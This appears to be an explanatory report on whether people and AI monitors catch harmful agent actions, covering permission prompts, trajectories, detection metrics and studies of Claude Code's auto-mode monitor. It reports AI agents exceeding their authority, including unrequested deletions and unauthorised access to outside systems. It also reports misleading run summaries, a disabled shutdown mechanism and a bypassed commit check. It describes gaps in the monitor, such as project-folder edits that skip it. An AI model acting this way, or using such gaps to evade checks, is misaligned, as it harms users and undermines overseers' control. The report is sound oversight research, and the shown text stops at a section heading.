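# Can people spot a misaligned AI agent from a quick look at its trajectory?

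## What a reviewer sees, and how detection is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files, operates a browser or sends messages, then reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Agents sometimes take misaligned actions, which are actions that go against what the user or developer wants, that nobody asked for, and that aren't simple mistakes. One example is sabotage, where an agent deliberately damages the work it was given.

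Developers and lawmakers rely heavily on people to catch such actions. A person approves an action before it runs, or looks over the finished run, and is supposed to stop whatever seems wrong. This is usually a quick look, lasting seconds or a few minutes, in which the reviewer neither redoes the agent's work nor tests it independently. Relying on it assumes that a competent person who glances at what an agent did, or is about to do, will notice harm. Researchers can test that assumption if they specify what the person had on the screen and what counts as noticing.

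### The record of one run

Software around the model records each run as it happens. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a trajectory (or transcript, or trace) as the complete record of a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and any other interactions. A tool call is an instruction from the agent to other software, such as a mail program.

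Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a mailbox by archiving newsletters and deleting old notifications. The trajectory opens with that instruction. The agent requests the list of messages and gets back 900 senders and subject lines. It writes that automated messages from no-reply addresses are clutter. It then deletes 340 messages by ID number in a single command, and the mail program confirms the deletion. In a closing note, the agent tells the user that it archived 212 newsletters and deleted 340 old notifications. Eleven of the 340 were security warnings about sign-ins from an unknown device, and two of those warnings were from the past week.

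How much of this a reviewer could catch depends on which part of it they are shown. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. Here it would show the delete command and its 340 numbers, which don't distinguish a security warning from a pizza coupon. Prompts for coding agents have the same defect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents treat users' files, lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports. The prompts gave the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

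The closing note is even weaker evidence. Its counts are correct, and the word "notifications" is broad enough to include the warnings, so a user who reads only the note has no reason to look further. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that auditors check such summaries against the raw action log, because an agent's account of a run can differ from what the agent did.

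The full trace contains the evidence, but a reviewer has to match the subject lines near the top against the deleted numbers further down. That is tedious with 900 messages, and real traces are much harder to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe a dense stream of reasoning, tool choices, plans and exchanges between components, produced faster than anyone can follow.

Even a complete trace doesn't show the state of the world after the run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A reviewer who reads only the transcript won't learn whether it does.

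### Where people rely on a quick look

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with read-only permission and asks before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands. Anthropic's security documentation makes the user responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms have converged on the same process, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a person and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. It adds that this kind of oversight is already under strain because people who get used to the prompts start approving without scrutiny.

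A second weakness, unrelated to attention, is that a permission covers a type of action rather than the task the user cares about. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. The mailbox agent is an example, since it had permission to delete mail.

Partly because of approval fatigue, Anthropic has been moving away from approval prompts. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI monitor replaces the user at the prompt. The monitor is a model that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Auto mode still largely assumes human review, but at the end of the run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes engineers at Adobe and at the self-driving company Nuro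 who receive finished pull requests (proposed code changes that await approval), in Nuro's case after a night of unattended work. Edits inside the project folder skip the monitor because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people can review them afterwards through version control, the system that stores every change to the code. For high-stakes changes to production systems, the company still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves.

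EU law requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

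The article covers only high-risk systems, so many everyday agents fall outside it, and it does not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, pushed back the deadlines when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An annotated online edition of *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The article does not specify how long an overseer should look. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks set out what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point.

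### Odd, harmful, deliberate

When people say that a reviewer "caught" an agent, they may mean that the reviewer noticed something odd, recognised the harm, or worked out that the agent acted knowingly. The mailbox user, scrolling through the trace, might pause at a deleted warning from a sender called Account Security, but decide that such messages are mostly automated noise and miss the harm. Or the user might see that the warning mattered and restore it, but still not know whether the agent deleted it knowingly.

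An experiment that records only approvals and rejections doesn't distinguish between these. A reviewer who rejects the delete command just because they like to keep old mail is counted as having caught the problem, while one who found the command strange but approved it gets the same score as one who never read it.

Whether the action was deliberate is by far the hardest to judge, because a trajectory shows the agent's actions and stated reasons but not its motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. The essay describes ten alarming cases that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down,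 even when told not to. Investigators traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made the priority clear.

Reaching an answer like that takes experiments. The same essay outlines an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The model had to commit a small change to a code library full of existing errors, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check that blocked the commit. The investigators varied the number of errors and found that the model bypassed the check less often when there were fewer to fix. When they asked it what someone in that position should do, it never recommended leaving the errors. It also didn't steer reviewers away from its work when given the chance. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence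 of misalignment, and they add that they could easily be wrong.

Anthropic publicly revised a judgement of this kind in 2026. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it published a longer assessment of the same transcripts, for which its staff had re-run the models from points partway through with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They now found biased reasoning and recklessness, classed both as misalignment, and regretted having made strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". If the developer can misread a trajectory this way after days of work, a reviewer with two minutes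 is unlikely to determine the model's motive.

A reviewer also can't determine an agent's motive from whether it caused harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can do damage by accident and a misaligned one may do none.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in a file or web page it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The right response at the prompt is to block the action in all four cases. A reviewer who does so has recognised a harmful action, but has not necessarily spotted a misaligned agent. Almost all the experimental evidence on quick looks is about recognising harmful actions.

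### Hits, false alarms and AUC

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they flag. Some papers instead report the miss rate, which is 100% minus the hit rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does this for AI monitors.

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, had a language model judge 660 customer-service runs, most of which had failed silently. The model labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so its hit rate was very high, but it was useless as a detector because it also flagged nearly all the successful runs.

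A reviewer can usually get fewer false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode first runs a fast filter that errs toward flagging, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions and misses on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The filter alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the slower check added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

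AUC (area under the curve) measures detection without depending on a single threshold. Reviewers rate how suspicious each case is instead of answering yes or no, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. The curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. When Naagarajan and Streif scored their judge by its confidence in each verdict, its AUC was 0.433, no better than chance. Success in those runs depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite sign-off as a failed one.

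AUC can also make a reviewer seem better at detection than they are when harmful runs are rare. If there are 999 harmless runs for every harmful one, a reviewer with an AUC of 0.9, which sounds excellent, will on average rate about 100 harmless runs as more suspicious than the harmful one.

### When almost nothing is harmful

That ratio is the base rate, the share of reviewed cases that are harmful. If 100 of 100,000 agent runs are harmful, reviewers with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% will catch 70 of the harmful runs and miss 30. They will also flag 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Of the 10,060 flags, about 0.7% are correct, so somebody has to investigate roughly 144 flags for each harmful run they caught. At an hour per flag, investigating them all would take one person about five years.

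In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The same reviewers look very different as *b* changes:

| Harmful share of 100,000 runs | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35,000 | 5,000 | 87.5% |
| 5% | 3,500 | 9,500 | 27% |
| 1% | 700 | 9,900 | 6.6% |
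| 0.1% | 70 | 9,990 | 0.7% |

Experimenters prefer the top row's rate because when half the cases are harmful, a few dozen cases per person are enough to estimate a hit rate. For most deployed agents, the rate of harmful cases is presumably near the bottom row's or lower. Naagarajan and Streif adjust their own failure detector's results for lower failure rates. In one test set, where 87% of runs had failed, about 98% of the detector's flags were right. They calculate that 25% would be right at a failure rate of 5%, and only 6% at a rate of 1%.

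The hit rate and false alarm rate measured in a study may not hold in the workplace, even though neither depends mathematically on the base rate. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to evaluating medical tests, allows evaluators to reuse a diagnostic device's rates with a different base rate if the settings and populations are similar. This is harder to justify for human reviewers, because a volunteer who sees harm in half the cases soon learns to look for it, and people tend to miss more of what they seldom see.

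A small balanced study also can't precisely estimate the false alarm rate, which matters most. For even half their flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewers above would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07%, or one in every 1,400 or so harmless runs. If a study's participants flag none of its 50 harmless cases, their true false alarm rate could still plausibly be nearly 6%, which would produce almost 6,000 false alarms over 99,900 harmless runs.

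The available figures for real base rates are minimums, because they count only what somebody found. Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts after its security incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. The search found only the four incidents the company already knew about, which involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which the company's own testers set off on purpose. No real conversation reached the highest alert level. Milder overreach is surely more common, so the base rate depends heavily on how bad an action must be to count.

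Approval rates are also hard to interpret because dangerous commands are rare. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back on some things. But if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to show people a command known to be dangerous and count how many stop it.

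## Seconds per decision: 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic ran such an experiment and published the results on 7 August 2026, in the post that announced auto mode as the default. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so none of the code was theirs. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

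Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it would not run anything harmful. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Any refusal counted as a catch, whatever the reason.

Anthropic calls the participants "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the chart caption, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on a blog the next day. The difference matters because spotting a dangerous command takes some familiarity with the command line, the text interface developers and agents use to give a computer instructions. Anthropic doesn't report how experienced the group was, and it doesn't list the commands in its post. An incident inside the company gives an idea of what it considers dangerous. During a long session, Claude tried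 to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

Auto mode's monitor then judged the same commands. It sees less of the run than a user could, because Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This stops the agent from talking the monitor into a bad decision and shortens the record. When Anthropic tried including the missing text, the monitor did worse on its test set of overeager actions. The monitor compares each action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then checks whether the user authorised it.

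### What people stopped and what the monitor stopped

The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), and the monitor blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the monitor allowed. By subtraction, both blocked the command in 137 sessions and both allowed it in 110.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
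|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the monitor could have vetoed the command, together they would have stopped it in 943 of 1,053 cases, or 89.6%. A person clicking through prompts would have added just over half a percentage point to what the monitor caught alone.

People also did worst on the commands that the monitor missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). If human and monitor catches had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The most likely reason they stopped fewer is that some commands were harder than others for both people and the monitor to recognize as dangerous. This weakens the case for relying on human reviewers to catch what the monitor misses, although six catches are too few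 to support a firm conclusion.

With 1,053 testers, chance is unlikely to explain the low human score. The standard error of a proportion *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.1 percentage points here, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 11.6% to 15.8%. The same calculation for the monitor gives 86.9% to 90.7%, but that range is less trustworthy because the experimenters may have reused a short list of commands, in which case the monitor faced far fewer than 1,053 separate problems.

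These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for differences between these testers and people using agents in their own work, which are a much bigger concern.

Each person also saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the 13.6% average whether everyone has roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing or whether a seventh of people notice nearly everything and the rest nearly nothing. If everyone had the same chance, two people looking independently would catch about 25% between them. If a few people are reliably vigilant, it would make more sense for an employer to find them and give them the job.

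### Early prompts and late ones

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

The obvious explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop reading prompts they have approved dozens of times. This fits what developers report. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had grown less careful with them over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

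The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was in each group. Someone who approves every prompt immediately gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them. If the swap came at a fixed time, or after a certain amount of work, the late group would contain more of these fast clickers, and people's attention would have decayed less than the fall suggests. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

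Either way, fatigue can't be the main reason for the low score, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would probably help, but on these figures they would bring the catch rate back up to 17% at most.

The decline also makes the 13.6% average slightly arbitrary, since it depends on when the swaps happened. If more of them had come after the fiftieth prompt, the average would have been closer to 5%. Long agent sessions are common, so the lower figure may be more relevant for many users.

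### What people do at their own prompts

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code (93% in an earlier Anthropic post) is, on its own, a poor guide to how careful users are. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, also a monitor, approved 99.1% of the real requests that reached it inside the company but denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions.

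Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts, while the testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts about as rarely as users do, they were over four times as likely to reject a dangerous prompt as an ordinary one, which suggests they were paying some attention. But they still failed to reject 86.4% of the dangerous prompts.

Users are much more willing to turn down a plan, rejecting 39% of them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it comes when the user has to think about the task anyway, whereas a prompt interrupts the user later with a line of code. The gap suggests that people engage with an agent's proposals when they can understand them and care about the answer. It doesn't show that they would notice a harmful plan, because most rejected plans are presumably unhelpful or badly aimed, and nobody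 has counted how many were dangerous.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. For most of them, the rule covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic usage study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users give it more autonomy.

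Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make people more careful when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This could be partly because heavy users hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

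They did find that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Perhaps a diff gives them something definite to check, but it could just as well be that careful people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to reject risky requests.

People say they are more careful than the experiment suggests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many people probably overestimate how often they look. It is less likely that most of the testers looked harder and still clicked "approve".

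### When the prompt is in plain language

A smaller study suggests that people can do much better in a few seconds if they understand what they are reading. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including the recipient or the amount of money.

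The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach (their hit rate) and 5.9% of the required actions (their false alarm rate). They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

The two results aren't directly comparable. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of harmless ones. Yan's actions were also milder, and several were things a reasonable person might welcome. Only four of the 34 participants blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 blocked a public post that the user was travelling. Those who approved the call may still have noticed that nobody asked for it.

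Even so, the study suggests that lack of time isn't the only problem. A person who can judge "post publicly that the user is traveling" in eight seconds may be unable to judge a shell command even after several minutes.

Yan also tested a design in which a model screened the actions first and sent the doubtful ones to a person. The model flagged all seven overreach actions and only three of the required ones, but the participants then approved 46% of the overreach. A monitor that detects a problem and leaves the decision to the user stops it only when the user says no. Claude Code's auto mode mostly avoids this by blocking the action without asking and letting the agent try another approach. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

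### Harm in real sessions

To supplement the experiment, Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, a 7 meant damage to a live production system, such as deleted rows in a customer database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

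Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the experiment, this is evidence about real damage, but it is much weaker evidence about what caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode has the same number of users and produces 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions or the flagging rates, so outsiders can't rule this out.

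Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, and some users will have followed that advice. Manual sessions would then include more work on production systems, where it is much easier to do damage of severity 7. Many users had also written rules to skip the prompts, so some commands in manual mode ran without anyone being asked, and those commands may have caused some of the harm.

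Finally, a model did the grading, and the post doesn't compare it with human graders. The result could shift if the model applied slightly different standards for how explicit a request was in the two kinds of transcript.

### How far to trust 13.6%

Several features of the experiment would lower the human score. The testers had nothing to lose, since the code belonged to someone else and was in an environment set up for a study. A person who reasons that nothing there can break may approve a destructive command without being careless. Practitioners generally behave this way. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they take more care at work than on personal projects. Someone about to wipe their own employer's database would presumably double-check more often than these testers did.

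Other features would push the score up. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The command was clearly dangerous, while many real ones are harmful only in context. It was also out of place in the session, since the experimenters had substituted it for the agent's real request. An agent that overreaches usually gets to the harmful step through a series of reasonable-looking ones.

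It's hard to say how these balance out. The largest gap in the published results is the testers' false alarm rate. If they refused 1% of harmless commands, they had a weak ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but if they refused 13%, they had none. The results also omit the monitor's false alarm rate on the testers' ordinary prompts. Anthropic earlier measured a rate of 0.4%, but on its own employees' traffic.

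Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It used the post to justify a change to its product, and also reported there that teams on auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The company commissioned the study, chose what counted as dangerous and built the monitor that was tested on the same commands. Even in good faith, it could easily have picked the kinds of commands that the monitor's rules already covered. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the default on every plan, so many users now depend on the study's conclusion.

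Still, the gap is too wide for these objections to explain easily. If real users were four times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch about 54% of clearly dangerous commands, still far fewer than the monitor. The experiment is evidence of how typical users handle obvious dangers, but it provides little evidence of what a careful expert would do. Anthropic conceded in an earlier engineering post that anyone who really does review each action would arguably be worse off switching.

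The experiment also didn't test whether people can recognise a misaligned agent. The experimenters wrote the dangerous command, so there was no motive behind it to detect. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that OpenAI's monitor, which judges requests one at a time, isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately conceals its aims.

### The same monitor on ambiguous requests

By contrast, an independent test of auto mode found that the monitor's whole system let through 81% of unauthorised actions (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*).

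Claude Code received 128 requests to tidy up after software work: deleting old branches of code, cancelling stale jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and removing old stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the targets and how much damage a mistake could do. In a typical request, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", which was listed next to similar jobs, some of them other people's. A fixed rule determined which targets each request covered, and everything else was off limits.

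The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorised. The monitor blocked 27 of those and allowed 115, which gives the 81% miss rate (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions. The monitor made little difference to how many whole tasks Claude Code finished safely, which was 29.7% with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode.

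The misses happened partly because many of the actions never reached the monitor. Edits inside the project folder skip it, and in this test some of the files there controlled the jobs and stored data. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited one of these files instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used the tool at hand and wasn't trying to evade anything. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits of this kind.

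But the monitor also missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that it did judge, so most of the difference from Anthropic's figures must come from the actions themselves.

| Test of the auto mode monitor | What it had to judge | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 sessions | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | Overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
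| Apollo Research with Anthropic, after improvements | Synthetic attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, only those the monitor checked | The same | 70% |

A command to wipe a production database is alarming no matter who asked for it, but a command to cancel job 4819 is alarming only if you know that the user meant job 4812 and that 4819 belongs to a colleague. The monitor often lacks this information because the list of jobs and their owners is in the tool results that Anthropic hides from it. Anthropic had already noticed this weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

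Ji and colleagues don't think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They built a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets were close neighbours, while Anthropic collected overeager actions from ordinary work. Their results come from one agent model, four kinds of artificial task and the version of the monitor in use in April 2026. Another model labelled each action as authorised or not, and its labels matched a human checker's in 44 of 50 cases. Anthropic has since given the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. In Anthropic's adversarial tests with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, such changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Nobody has published a repeat of the ambiguous-request test on the newer version.

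So the monitor's score depends heavily on the kind of danger, and the human score may too, though Ji and colleagues tested no human reviewers. The user who asked for the clean-up might do better than the monitor here because they know which jobs are theirs, but only if they read the number in the prompt.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, ran a later version of Claude Code and found that the monitor still didn't check file operations that Claude Code already allowed inside the working folder. Whoever reviews the finished run has to check those edits.

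## Five minutes per run: checking the work of a web-browsing agent

Someone who reviews a finished run has minutes instead of the seconds people spend on a permission prompt, and can see the whole trajectory instead of one command. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they probably knew better than most users what to look for.

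They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser. Its screen shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. At the end the agent writes a final answer. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, or chat with the agent while it works.

### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once, because people who use slow agents want to do other things while they wait. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who visit the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Twelve attempts produced an answer, and ten of those answers were wrong.

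If an adult day ticket costs *a*, the children's tickets cost *c* and *d*, and the passes cost *m* altogether, the family saves 4(2*a* + *c* + *d*) − *m*. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. The formula multiplies every ticket price by four, so an estimate that is $5 too high adds $20 to the apparent saving. The same error in the adult price adds $40, because there are two adults. In a similar task that the researchers used later, about the Seattle Children's Museum, the correct saving was only $61, so errors of this size can easily change a family's decision.

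Three of the six participants noticed that the agent had estimated the youth price, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching the browser at the right moment.

Some of the difficulty came from the question. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who realised this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price, or only weekend prices. A reviewer can't easily spot a departure from what the user wants if the user hasn't decided yet. Even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, ten answers were still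 wrong.

The other two tasks went better. Participants asked for a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and five of ten finished attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. One participant saw that a list had five of the six recipes and called it "probably good enough". Only one of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, and in that one the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read and believed the log, which recorded three items going into the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

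People also noticed warning signs and carried on. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it".

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and had trouble finding their place again when they came back to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter displays, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted.

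The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a paragraph that justified the answer and briefly described how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes doesn't want to bring guests. It left out most of the process.

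Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then reviewed finished runs. Each person saw three runs per design, two that had ended in a wrong answer and one that had ended in a right answer. They could still open the original trace. They judged whether the answer was correct, or said they had too little information to confirm it. The researchers had decided that this last verdict was acceptable on some of the tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

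| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but it's hard to say how much of that was due to the design. Each design had its own set of tasks, and the specification's tasks may have had errors that were easier to spot. One wrong answer in the flowchart's tasks was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, while one in the specification's tasks was a list of five gyms near a museum in West Virginia, only two of which belonged on the list. Chance could also plausibly explain the difference between the best and worst designs, which was just six judgements.

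People spent longer with the specification too, about nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the citation design. They went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. Several complained that the specification was confusing because it took facts out of context. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, this confusion may have been part of why the specification worked, since a reviewer who can't follow a summary has to look at the evidence.

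On average, participants liked the original trace least overall of the four displays. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best support checking the agent's work, the original trace came first.

### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often justified it by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Another found the steps logical and "would believe it is correct".

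This way of judging has some merit. A nonsensical plan is a good reason to reject an answer, and some participants caught errors by noticing that a step was missing. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone recommended by people with children, and a participant noticed that the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children.

But most of the errors in these studies were in how the agent carried out its plan. It went to a sensible page and failed to scroll down, or looked for the right price and guessed when it couldn't find it. A flowchart of such a run can look just like one of a successful run, because "look up ticket prices" is the right step whether or not the agent found them.

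Suppose, using invented figures, that the outline looks reasonable for 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong answers. A reviewer who initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise this to about 51% on seeing a reasonable outline. The same reasoning holds for any display that shows the kind of thing an agent did without showing whether it worked. A reasonable outline feels like much stronger evidence than it is, because the reviewer has read the whole process, understood it and found nothing wrong.

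Evidence on the screen reassured people in much the same way. Some accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material for each criterion they had thought of. Several hadn't opened all the screenshots behind a claim, and several believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something important.

### Thirteen errors caught with either display

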